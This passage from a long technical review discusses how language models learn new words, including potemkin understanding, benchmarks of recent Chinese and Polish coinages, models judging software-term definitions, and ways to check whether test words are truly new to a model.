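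Requests for two concepts at once scored 52% when the words were trained on one fixed instruction and 76% when they were trained with varied instructions. Park and colleagues found that asking for both of their words at once lowered the score for short answers from 95.5% to 84.5%, and the score for child-friendly answers from 69.2% to 23.4%.

Negation looks better, at 76% with one instruction and 89% with varied instructions that included "not". However, Hewitt and colleagues score a negated request as 100 minus the gap closed. Gemma doesn't normally flatter, so a model that ignored "not ___" would score 100%. A more convincing test would check whether the negated word pushes the model past its usual behaviour in the opposite direction. Park and colleagues give one example of this. When Mistral was asked to explain language processing, its answers were more technical with "not" before the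 child-friendly word than with the word alone, and more technical still with "anti-" before it.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether a model can combine new words in *Skill Neologisms*. They trained a small model to carry out seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and then froze its weights. They taught it two more operations as new words, each made of 20 trainable vectors. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL turns odd digits into 0 and even ones into 1, so 472 becomes 101. The model had never seen the two words together, but it could often apply SHIFT and then INV-POL, turning 472 into 110. It was more accurate than the same model with 10 to 100 examples of each operation in its prompt. Every answer is right or wrong, so the test needs no judge, and copying an example doesn't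 help.

Accuracy depended heavily on how they taught the words. For each word, they left one familiar operation out of the training and later tested the word in combination with it. A model that had practised INV-POL only on its own got 36% of these combinations right on average, compared with 85% for one that had practised it in combinations of up to three operations. For SHIFT, accuracy rose from 46% to 72%.

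Berthon and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2 3B a word for each of two kinds of argument and asked it for short texts that used both kinds. With both words in the prompt, the model did well on both kinds, although it had learned the words separately. The prompts also defined each kind and gave an example, so the experiment only tested whether the words improved the model's use of arguments already explained to it.

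### Obeying a word without recognising what it names

A language model that can write with a new word may not recognise the word's concept in an answer it is shown, though we would expect a person who can flatter on request to recognise flattery. Africa and Holmes showed two small Qwen models an answer and asked whether it contained the concept, or showed them two answers and asked which had more of it. The models failed in 11 of 12 trials when the word had been trained only through "Give me a ___ answer", but almost always passed when it had been trained on direct questions about the concept.

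Part of that difference comes from practice, since the successful words were trained on the same kinds of question. The trials also didn't measure whether the failed words could steer the models, so training may have failed entirely for some of them. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high gap score as proof that the model knows what the word means. An embedding can push a model towards short answers without giving it a concept of shortness that it can apply elsewhere.

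A model can also answer questions about a word correctly when the word has only a weak effect, or none, on its behaviour. Africa and Holmes trained words for reckless advice, and the models scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on the recognition and comparison questions about them. But when one of these words was the whole system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), it multiplied the odds of a reckless answer by only about 2 to 5 in Qwen and had no effect in Gemma. An English sentence such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" multiplied the odds by at least 50. This comparison favours the sentence, because a single word on its own isn't an instruction.

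None of this requires the model to write the new word. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues let their model write its new words, but they never trained it to. When they asked it about the child-friendly word, it sometimes produced made-up words such as "Poornessily", which they suspect were failed attempts to write the new word.

Africa and Holmes also trained an output embedding and asked the models to name the behaviour in an answer. Gemma scored between 0.44 and 0.65 for reckless advice on sports and finance, well below its scores for recognising the behaviour. Qwen and OLMo scored between 0.69 and 1.00. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* tests whether a model shown a picture of several creatures gives "I see the wugs" a higher probability than "I see the wug". Both tests prompt the model for the word at a fixed point. A harder test would be to describe a wet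 umbrella and a puddle on the hall floor, ask what happened, and see whether the model uses *trunnick* unprompted.

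## When defining a word and applying it come apart

A model may write short answers on command and still fail to recognise a short answer. Such gaps also occur with words a model has read thousands of times. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

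*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, façades with no houses behind them. The paper argues that it undermines the common practice of giving models tests designed for people and interpreting their scores as if people had taken the tests.

### The potemkin argument

The argument begins with what it means to understand a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, so "haiku" is a concept, while the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is only a fact. Let *X* be all the texts that bear on the concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation is a function that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0):

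$$f: X \to \{0, 1\}$$

Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and understanding the concept means having that interpretation. An examiner cannot check this directly because *X* is far too large to test in full.

Examiners manage anyway, according to the next premise, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If *F*<sub>h</sub> contains all the interpretations that people hold, then *S* is a keystone when

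$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

Suppose that people misread *trunnick* in only two ways: some think that it means any puddle, and others that it means a wet umbrella.

| Is this a trunnick? | Correct answer | "Any puddle" | "A wet umbrella" | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water under a dripping umbrella in a hall | yes | yes | no | yes |
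| A puddle in the road | no | yes | no | no |
| A wet umbrella on a hook | no | no | yes | no |
| Water under a dripping umbrella in a school | yes | yes | no | **no** |

The top two questions form a keystone, because each of the two misreadings leads to a wrong answer on one of them. The model in the last column gets both right but wrongly answers no to whether there can be a trunnick in a school, so the school question is a potemkin. No person in this example makes that mistake, so an examiner who had only people in mind would not think to ask about schools.

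Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. In their abstract, they go further and say that human tests are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This doesn't follow from their formal argument. A model could have very strange misunderstandings, and the test would still work as long as every wrong interpretation the model might have led to a wrong answer on some keystone question. So a tester can repair a human test by finding out how models go wrong and adding questions that catch those errors.

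A score on a human test is also still partly useful. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% of a sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of similar questions right. CoLLEGe's score on GRE fill-in-the-blank questions likewise predicts its score on more of them. The argument only rules out inferring, from that score or from a good definition, that the model can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

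### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models first defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. For every concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set it three kinds of task:

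- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- **Generate:** write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that contains the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after a correct definition. It came to 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These figures are on different scales. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate there to make 1 stand for pure guessing:

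$$\text{potemkin rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. They would have scored the same by knowing 45% of the answers and tossing a coin for the rest. The other two rates are plain error rates, so classification, which looks like the worst task, actually had the fewest errors. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the rates for its seven models average 0.55.)

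The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. This table gives plain error rates, averaged over the seven models:

| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The highest figure, 71%, comes from tasks that require much more than understanding the concept. In one, the model had to fill a three-by-three payoff table with distinct numbers so that a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal (no player can do better without another doing worse). Many students who can define Pareto optimality would need several attempts. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits. Weighting the three subjects equally would lower the error rate for editing from 40% to 35%.

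The answer key for the biases is open to dispute. The models had to say whether the writers of 40 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting" showed particular biases, such as assuming that other people have selfish motives. Three psychologists judged each case, and the majority decided the answer. When they split two to one, a model that agreed with the minority was marked wrong even though an expert had given the same answer. When the models had to invent examples of biases instead, they got only 16% wrong, the lowest figure in the table.

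### Models that mark their own answers

A model that fails to apply a concept correctly could be using a consistent but slightly wrong version of it, or no stable version. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts and later judge whether each was an example. On average, the judgments contradicted the models' original answers 11% of the time, which is doubled to give an "incoherence" score of 0.22.

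GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, while the other seven models averaged less than 6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contradicted itself in under 2%. The paper's conclusion that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than the rest.

Another procedure needs no human markers and works for any subject:

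1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each one, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. It then marks the answers as correct or incorrect, without being told which is which.

The marks disagreed with what the model had set out to write in 31% of cases, which gives a potemkin rate of 0.62 after doubling. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

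Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate of 0.62 a lower bound because it leaves out any of its own mistakes that a model approves. But it is a lower bound on errors of all kinds, including some that aren't misunderstandings, such as slips in arithmetic and "subtle errors" that turn out to be harmless. This may be why o3-mini had a rate of 0.66 even though it almost never contradicted itself about the 32 concepts. Reporting the marks separately for intended right answers and intended wrong answers would help to test this explanation.

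### Whether people can apply what they define

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it. They write that "we have faith" in this for haikus, but they didn't test it. Psychologists and economics students supplied examples and judgements, but the researchers didn't ask people to define the 32 concepts and then do the same tasks as the models. The researchers also say that people who understand the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and they support this with examples chosen to show it.

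*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the assumption that people who pass a keystone understand the concept obviously wrong, because students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* likewise says that exams don't always reflect what students can do and that they favour people who are good at exams. If people can answer a set of questions without understanding the concept, those questions aren't a keystone, and a model that does the same is failing in a way that people also fail.

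The post's author also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and halves every number to undo it. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates in their main table, so the post's figures of 20% for generating and editing should be 40%. Even at 20%, the post's author doubts that people would fail so often, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems fair for the haikus and rhymes, but less so for the payoff tables.

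Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They note that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times, so they tried stricter keystones that required correct classifications as well as a definition. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions about it correctly. When the keystone was a definition alone, the models that did better than chance passed for 19% of concepts. When it also included four correct classifications, the figure was 40%, which they call a modest gain.

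The increase is more substantial given how hard it is to get ten out of ten. A model that understood every concept but answered 5% of questions incorrectly would get a perfect score only 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%, of the time. Four correct uses took the models about halfway from 19% to that 60%. This suggests that a definition followed by a few applications is much better evidence that a model has learned a new word than a definition alone.

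Carelessness is also a problem for the definition of a potemkin. An interpretation has to match the correct one on every text in *X*, so a single wrong answer counts as a misunderstanding. By that standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables of one haiku doesn't understand haikus. The potemkin rate doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings, as we normally do by asking again, or by pointing out the mistake and seeing whether the person corrects it.

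A model may understand some concepts and still misapply them because it can't hear. At least four of the 12 literary concepts depend on how words sound: haikus, slant rhymes, Shakespearean sonnets and anapests (a poetic foot of two unstressed syllables and a stressed one). A language model processes tokens and has to learn about sound from what people have written about it. Similarly, a person deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly and still misjudge whether "soft" rhymes with "out". We would say that this person understands rhyme but can't hear it. If a tester wants to know whether the model can write a rhyming poem, the reason for the failure doesn't matter.

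People can also use language well without being able to explain it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes a five-year-old who uses language very well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Lupyan writes, "What counts is use!" Models can show the same gap. Gemma, for example, overused "like" on command but described the habit badly. Lupyan adds that models trained only to predict text seem unable to judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, although the probabilities they assign reflect grammar. A little further training on instructions seems to give them this ability, even when none of the instructions concern grammar. So a definition test can also underestimate what a model has learned about a word.

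### Chinese coinages and the form of the answer

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on that study when it compares potemkins to a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model knows what to do but doesn't do it. Evidence about newer models comes from other tests. The most useful is *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 4,759 recent Chinese words and phrases.

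Each model first defined the expression without seeing it in a sentence, and another model compared the definition with a reference. Then came a second task that depended on how people had formed the expression. For three types, the model had to write out the original form behind the new one. People sometimes split a character into its parts, for example, and write 口区 for 呕, "to vomit". They also replace words with others that sound similar, or with numbers, so that 886 stands for "bye-bye". For the other six types, the model chose among four options. Here are the results for the best model, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.1:

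| Type of expression | Second task | Kimi-K2.5: defines | Kimi-K2.5: second task | GPT-5.1: defines | GPT-5.1: second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split characters | write the original | 82.6% | 59.1% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Similar-sounding characters | write the original | 70.8% | 68.2% | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Numbers | write the original | 72.4% | 79.3% | 44.8% | 72.4% |
| Old words with new meanings | choose | 67.1% | 97.8% | 54.9% | 96.5% |
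| Newly coined words | choose | 66.1% | 82.0% | 49.1% | 73.5% |
| Foreign borrowings | choose | 61.7% | 88.6% | 42.5% | 86.4% |

In the first row, Kimi looks like a potemkin, because it can explain many split characters that it can't restore. In the fourth row, which covers old words with new meanings, both models do far better at the second task than at defining. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, the form of the answer is a more likely explanation than a general ability to define words without being able to use them. Writing a definition is harder than picking one of four options, and reproducing an exact string can be harder than either.

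The drop from 82.6% to 59.1% is also based on very few words. The first figure fits 19 correct answers out of 23, and the second fits 13 out of 22. Zhao and colleagues report that Kimi failed to restore 38.9% of the split characters it had defined, which matches 7 out of 18. That leaves two characters it restored but could not define. If both tasks were equally hard, an imbalance of seven to two or greater would occur about 18% of the time.

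In one of the failures that Zhao and colleagues print, Kimi correctly explained that 口区 is the character 呕 split in two. But when it had to restore the original, it wrote 呕吐, the usual two-character word for vomiting, which the exact-match scoring counted as wrong. In nine of the ten printed failures, the model's definition already contained the original form or the characters that make it up. These examples suggest that the models could identify the source when defining the new expression, but wrote a more common expression with a similar meaning when they had to give only the source. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that models cannot reliably trace the new expression to its source, because the texts they learn from rarely connect the two.

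Such failures still matter, because a synonym would not help someone who needed the exact original, say to search for it. But they don't show that the model misunderstood the expression, and scoring the restorations as leniently as the definitions would remove some of them. The failures were more varied among the 377 expressions that use similar-sounding characters, a much larger group. Kimi failed to restore 27.9% of the expressions in this group that it could define. Of these failures, 38% were paraphrases, 33% were unrelated expressions, and 27% were copies of the new expression.

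GPT-5.1's score of 96.5% on new meanings probably overstates how many of them it has learned. In this task, four sentences contain the same word, three in its ordinary sense and one in the new sense, and the model has to pick out the sentence that uses the new sense. One question uses 养鱼, "to keep fish", which has also come to mean stringing along several romantic prospects. Three of the sentences are about ponds, feeding and a farm, and the fourth is about a woman who flirts with several people at once. A model can find the odd one out without having come across the new meaning. Gemma3-4B, a small model, defined only 19% of these words correctly but still got 91% of the questions right.

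Zhao and colleagues also tested people, but only on definitions. Three native speakers averaged 85.6%, compared with Kimi's 67.7%. Some of the lost marks came from the scoring, because people who correctly explained a borrowed word as meaning "cat" could lose the mark for not mentioning that it came from Japanese. Without human scores on the second tasks, we can't say whether the models' gaps are unusual.

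Zhao and colleagues added example sentences for 1,058 expressions that three leading models had all failed to define. The models could then define 37% to 50% of the expressions with one sentence and 53% to 67% with three. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already had the knowledge and needed context to bring it out. But a model could also have worked out the meaning from the sentences alone, as people do with *trunnick*. Replacing each expression with a placeholder token would show how much the earlier knowledge contributed.

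### Judging definitions of software terms

Recognising a correct definition is yet another ability, and a model can lack it even for technical terms. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard. They made a false version of each by removing a phrase or by replacing important words with related ones. For instance, the standard defines a *hyperparameter* as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and the way it is trained, and the false version leaves out "of a neural network". Six models then judged whether each definition was correct:

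| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

Ejaz and colleagues expected the models to recognise correct definitions, which the models had probably read in training, and to miss false ones. Five of the six models did the opposite, largely because they rejected most definitions, whether correct or false. A model that always answered "incorrect" would catch every false definition and average 50%, so the high figures in the middle column mean little without those in the first.

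Ejaz and colleagues also read 50 of each model's explanations for rejecting correct definitions. For five of the models, between 86% and 98% of these explanations were wrong, often because the model had invented a fault. The exception was GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whose objections were accurate in 62% of cases but stricter than the standard required.

A simpler reason for some of the rejections may be that the models never saw the term. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a space for the definition but none for the term. If the models received the prompt as printed, they had to decide whether a description of some variable in a neural network was correct without knowing that it was supposed to define *hyperparameter*. A careful reader might well reject it too. Running the test again with the term included would show how much of the bias towards rejection remains.

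Some of the false definitions are nearly true. In the standard's definition of standby redundancy, spare parts stay idle until a failure occurs "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 accepted a version without those last words, but mentioned the primary element in its own explanation. It had supplied the missing detail from what it had already learned, much as a human reader would. Ejaz and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure to notice the omission, but it is also a sign that the model had learned the concept.

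None of the models had to write a definition or use a term, so the study can't show whether a model can do one without the other. The study does matter for tests that use a model as the judge, because a judge that tends to reject correct definitions would make every method of teaching new words look worse. Giving the judge a reference definition should reduce this risk. So should asking it which of two definitions is better, since it then can't reject both unless ties are allowed.

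### Known words and newly taught ones

All three studies test words that the models could have seen in training, rather than words that researchers have just taught them. Definitions of *haiku* appear in many books and web pages, so a model can repeat one without being able to count syllables. *Trunnick* has no published definition to repeat, so a model that defines it correctly after seeing only the three example sentences must have worked out the meaning from how the word is used. That is better evidence of understanding than a memorised definition, although it doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the word correctly.

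If researchers teach a model a word by giving its definition, asking for the definition afterwards shows almost nothing, so they have to test whether the model can apply it. WinoDict does this by defining an invented verb and then using it in a puzzle, such as working out who "plested" violence. People were also less accurate when an invented word replaced the familiar verb, though their accuracy fell less than PaLM's. So people don't always apply a correct definition in front of them either, and the model's score alone overstates how much of the gap between defining and applying is specific to the model.

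A better experiment would teach models and people a few hundred new words from the same example sentences. Both would define each word and then judge whether it applies in a dozen cases, including some as unexpected as the trunnick in a school. They would do each task twice, once in their own words and once by choosing among options, so that the answer format didn't determine the result. The researchers could then sort each learner's words into four groups, as Zhao and colleagues did, by whether the learner defined them correctly and whether it applied them correctly. Repeating the questions on another day would help separate slips from misunderstandings. If models correctly defined but misapplied many more words than people did, in both answer formats, that would be strong evidence for the potemkin argument.

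## Whether the word was new to the model

An experiment like this needs words that are new to the model, and most of the tests described so far don't use any. CoLLEGe-GRE replaces *reticent* with a new token, but *reticent* almost certainly appeared many times in LLaMA-2's training data. The model can infer from the invented sentence about a grandfather who kept changing the subject that the token means roughly *reticent* or *quiet*, and then answer the question about Mary using what it learned about those words in training. Finding a synonym this way is much easier than learning a new concept.

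CoLLEGe's design makes this more likely. RoBERTa was trained to predict masked words, so the vectors it produces for the grandfather sentence probably contain its predictions. Teehan and colleagues also trained the generator to produce embeddings that affect LLaMA's predictions as the original word does, and an embedding that imitated a close synonym would nearly do that.

Sometimes the model's definition contains the hidden word. Wang and colleagues print definitions of eight hidden words and phrases from CoLLEGe-DefGen, and this happened with two of them. One was *board up*, hidden in a sentence about what residents do to their windows before a hurricane. The unadapted Llama-3 8B defined it as "to prepare for a hurricane by boarding up windows". The other was *soothing*, which a Minnow-trained model defined as "a soothing, calming, or quiet sound".

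Adults also often learn a new word by matching it to a meaning they already know. Someone who meets *reticent* for the first time may well take it to mean *quiet*, and we would still say that they had learned something. So these tests measure a useful ability. But Teehan and colleagues describe their method as learning new concepts, and a good score on *reticent* is weak evidence that a model has learned one.

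### What can be new about a word

| What is new | Example | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Form | *reticent* behind a new token | which known meaning the token has |
| Meaning | *ice*, for a petrol car that takes an electric car's charging spot | that a familiar word has another meaning |
| Both | *trunnick* | a form, and a meaning that no known word has |

*Rizz* belongs in the top row because it was a new spelling for a familiar idea, being good at flirting. The tweet that Teehan and colleagues print ends with "Just complete negative game", and *game* is older slang for the same skill, so a model that knows *game* has little left to learn about what *rizz* means.

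When an existing word such as *ice* gains a new meaning, the model's knowledge of the old meaning interferes. Zheng and colleagues, who give this example, found that models tend to define and translate such words literally. These words are also hard to test because it is difficult to tell when the new meaning first appeared, so Lee and colleagues left them out of KoNeoBench.

### Definitions learned by heart

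A model may also recognise the sentence. The clearest case comes from the Oxford dataset, where some example sentences don't contain the word they are meant to illustrate. The sentence for *accent* is about a red light that gave the central figure "increased emphasis". Wang and colleagues gave this sentence to the largest FLAN-T5 definition model and asked what "wug" meant, although "wug" wasn't in the sentence either. The model answered "special importance or significance", which is the dictionary's definition of *accent* word for word.

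The model could have inferred the meaning from *emphasis*, which means the same thing here, but it is unlikely to have produced the exact wording by chance. It also reproduced the definition of *impeach*: given a sentence about lawyers who tried to "wug" the credibility of witnesses, it produced "to challenge the honesty or veracity of", which differs from the dictionary only in the added "to". Giulianelli and colleagues had trained the model on other entries from the same dictionary, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of the data. Replacing the word with "wug" doesn't help if the model can recall the definition from the rest of the sentence.

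Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own tests, Llama-3 could be recalling meanings instead of learning them, because it may have seen both the test words and the example sentences in training. They reply that the unadapted model still had room to improve, and that Minnow training achieved some of that improvement. This shows that the unadapted model's recall was imperfect, but not what improved, because Minnow training could have made Llama-3 better at recognising familiar words behind a placeholder.

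### Words from after the training data ends

A tester can avoid much of this by using words coined after the model's training data ends. CoLLEGe-Slang does this only in part. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives September 2022 as the end of LLaMA-2's training data. One of CoLLEGe's slang terms, *beige flag* (a harmless but annoying habit), appeared in mid-2023, so LLaMA-2 can't have known it. But the tweets for the 80 hand-picked terms date from both before and after September 2022, and a term can be older than its tweets. The other 120 terms could be much older. A separate score for the terms that first appeared after September 2022 would be more convincing than the overall 60%, though even if all 80 hand-picked terms qualified, that score would have a standard error of about 5.5 points.

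NewTerm, the test that Deng and colleagues built, is meant to keep up with the models. They collected the terms that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries added in 2022 and in 2023 (each "year" runs to the following March) and chose 300 from each. To avoid terms that are easy to guess, they had a version of GPT-4 guess each meaning from the spelling and favoured the terms it got most wrong. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, which ask a model to pick a likely cause or effect, fill in a blank or judge whether a sentence is plausible. Fifteen models answered with and without the definition in the prompt:

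| Terms added in | Guessing | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33% | 57.7% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | 33% | 66.2% | 88.0% |

Without the definition, the models still did far better than guessing, and prior knowledge of the terms can't fully explain this. The oldest GPT-4 version, with training data up to September 2021, scored 67% on the 2022 terms, while a version with data up to December 2023 scored 69%. Both scored 76% on the 2023 terms. Many questions must therefore be answerable without knowing the term, although the older version may have had an advantage because it wrote and filtered the questions.

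The small difference between the two versions also suggests that the newer one had learned few of the terms. Deng and colleagues compared how well the oldest and newest model in each family guessed the meanings. By this rough measure, the newest GPT model had learned 67 of the 300 terms from 2022. So a model may not know a word even if the word was in use before its training data was collected.

A term that is new to the dictionary can be decades old in the training data, because dictionaries are slow to add terms. The project's GitHub page, *NewTerm++* by hexuandeng, lists a sample entry for *ADA*, the Americans with Disabilities Act, which became law in 1990.

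Lee and colleagues dated their Korean words more carefully, by searching a news archive of about 130 outlets for the first use of each. This takes a lot of work, since their software found 1.6 million candidates over five years, of which 1,269 survived filtering and expert review, and the experts added 516 by hand. A word may still circulate on forums, where a model can learn it, before any newspaper prints it. The dates do seem informative, because models defined the more recent words less well when given only the word. The decline was smaller when they were also given a usage example.

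These tests also become outdated as models are trained on more recent text. The newest English edition of NewTerm covers terms up to March 2025, but the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in KoAGE, runs to February 2026. NewTerm's GitHub page publishes the terms and questions, so later models can learn from the test.

### Invented concepts and models trained from scratch

Invented concepts don't go out of date in the same way. The chimeras are new as blends, but they are odd things to learn, and each example sentence is about only one of the two parents. For the blend of alligator and rattlesnake, one sentence puts the new word in brackets after "jacare", the Portuguese for a caiman. A model could recognise an alligator there and a snake in another sentence without forming the idea of a cross between them. WinoDict's invented verbs mostly have ordinary dictionary meanings, so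 only their form is new. Its 20 puzzles about meanings with no single English word are better examples to follow, and so is *trunnick*, but someone has to think of each concept and write sentences that make it clear.

Wang and colleagues took the most thorough approach by training models from scratch on text without the test words. On the four-way matching task, these small models did about as well as Llama-3 8B, both with speech to children (72% against 71%) and with the more varied BabyLM collection (77% against 78%). They can't have been recalling the test words, so their scores are good evidence that a model can learn to use a new form from a few sentences.

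These results are weaker evidence about new concepts than about new words. Wang and colleagues treated each form of a word as a separate word, so a model that had never seen *ski* could still have learned from *skiing*. Synonyms also stayed in the training text. To make the concept new, they would have had to remove every related form and synonym, and even then a model could piece together much of the meaning from descriptions.

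The method is also impractical for large models. Wang and colleagues' models have about 87 million and 103 million parameters, and each took less than a day to train on one graphics processor. The one trained on speech to children has a vocabulary of only 2,179 words. Models this small can match sentences, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them on writing definitions. Repeating the experiment with a model that writes good definitions would require training it again from scratch, and each new set of test words would require another run.

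### Hints in the sentences and the placeholder

Even a new word can be too easy if the example sentences reveal its meaning. GPT-4 had already learned the words when it wrote the sentences for Teehan and colleagues, so it used them in typical contexts. In the sentence for *willies*, a creaking door and flickering candles were "enough to give anyone the" new word. English speakers fill that gap with *creeps*, and LLaMA probably would too. CoLLEGe's correct definition, a feeling of unease, may come more from this set phrase than from anything it learned about the word.

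A tester can catch such sentences by having a model fill the gap with an ordinary word before the test. If it usually writes *willies* or *creeps*, the sentence makes the meaning too easy to guess. Throwing out every sentence that allows a good guess would leave only uninformative ones, so it is better to keep the guessable sentences and report their scores separately.

The spelling of an invented placeholder can also suggest a meaning, both to people and to models. In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 define 146 invented words without any context. It defined *calcanism*, which sounds like *volcanism*, as the study of lava and ash. The researchers then showed people two words and two definitions and asked which belonged together. People chose GPT-3's pairing 71% of the time for pairs of invented nouns and 60% for pairs of invented verbs, compared with 50%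 for guessing. People did better than chance even when the words had no revealing endings such as *-ist* or *-ism*.

"Wug" and "dax" are also famous, which is a further problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3 defined "wug" as "a type of bird" in one case and as "a hypothetical word used in linguistic research" in another. The second definition is true of "wug", but in that case the word stood for *repressor gene*. A made-up form can also clash with the grammar. Replacing *skiing* with "dax" gives "Susie goes dax in the winter", which loses the *-ing* that marks the activity. Wang and colleagues recommend placeholders that keep such endings. Using several made-up forms for each word and averaging the scores would also reduce the influence of any one spelling.

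### Subtracting what the examples didn't teach

A tester can estimate how much the examples contributed by running the same test without them. Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues (2025), in *NeoN*, did this with 81 Polish words that a University of Warsaw dictionary registered in 2024. Two models defined each word, and GPT-4o marked the definitions against human-written ones:

| Model | Correct with no examples | With three | With five | Gain from five |
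|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 69 | 71 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 76 | 78 | 43 |

Llama could already define 22 of the words, even though its training data ends in December 2023. Some were probably in use before the dictionary added them. Others may be easy to work out from their parts, as *unfriendować* ("to unfriend") is for anyone who knows English. Without the control, all 71 correct definitions would have been mistaken for learning.

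DeepSeek-R1 got more words right in the end but gained fewer, because it had fewer left to learn. It is fairer to divide the gain by the room for improvement. If *S* is the share of correct answers, then

$$\text{share learned} = \frac{S_{\text{own examples}} - S_{\text{no examples}}}{1 - S_{\text{no examples}}}$$

This gives 49/59 (83%) for Llama and 43/46 (93%) for DeepSeek-R1. In a multiple-choice test, the same calculation removes the points a model gets by guessing or from the wording of the question.

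Examples can also raise a score without teaching the word, for instance by making the model write more fluently. To measure this, a tester can teach the token with sentences about another word, such as *horsecar*, and score the model's definition against the reference for *willies*. BERTScore gives even incoherent definitions about 75 out of 100, so a fluent definition of a streetcar should also get a high score. Only the points that the *willies* sentences add above that score are evidence that the model learned about *willies*. In a multiple-choice test, the tester should leave the other word out of the options, because its sentences would point to a wrong answer and make the difference between the two sets of sentences look too large.

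Neither subtraction removes the effect of hidden synonyms. Without examples, the model cannot connect the placeholder to *reticent*, so it can recognize the word only after it is given the right sentences. A tester could check for this recognition by first asking the model to define the real words, then comparing scores for the words it can define with scores for those it can't. The two groups would need equally informative sentences and equally difficult meanings.

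A simpler check is to replace the learned token with a familiar near-synonym and run the test again. If *quiet* scores as well as the token, the score is no evidence that the model learned more than a synonym. *Quiet* would fit the question about Mary, so a harder question would have to depend on how *reticent* differs from *quiet*.

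## Whether the meaning stays when the examples are removed

Llama-3.3-70B could define most of the Polish words in NeoN after reading five examples of each. It took the meanings from the prompt, so in a new conversation without the examples it would presumably lose most of what it had gained. A model can also store a meaning, either in the word's embedding, as with CoLLEGe and token tuning, or in its other parameters through further training.

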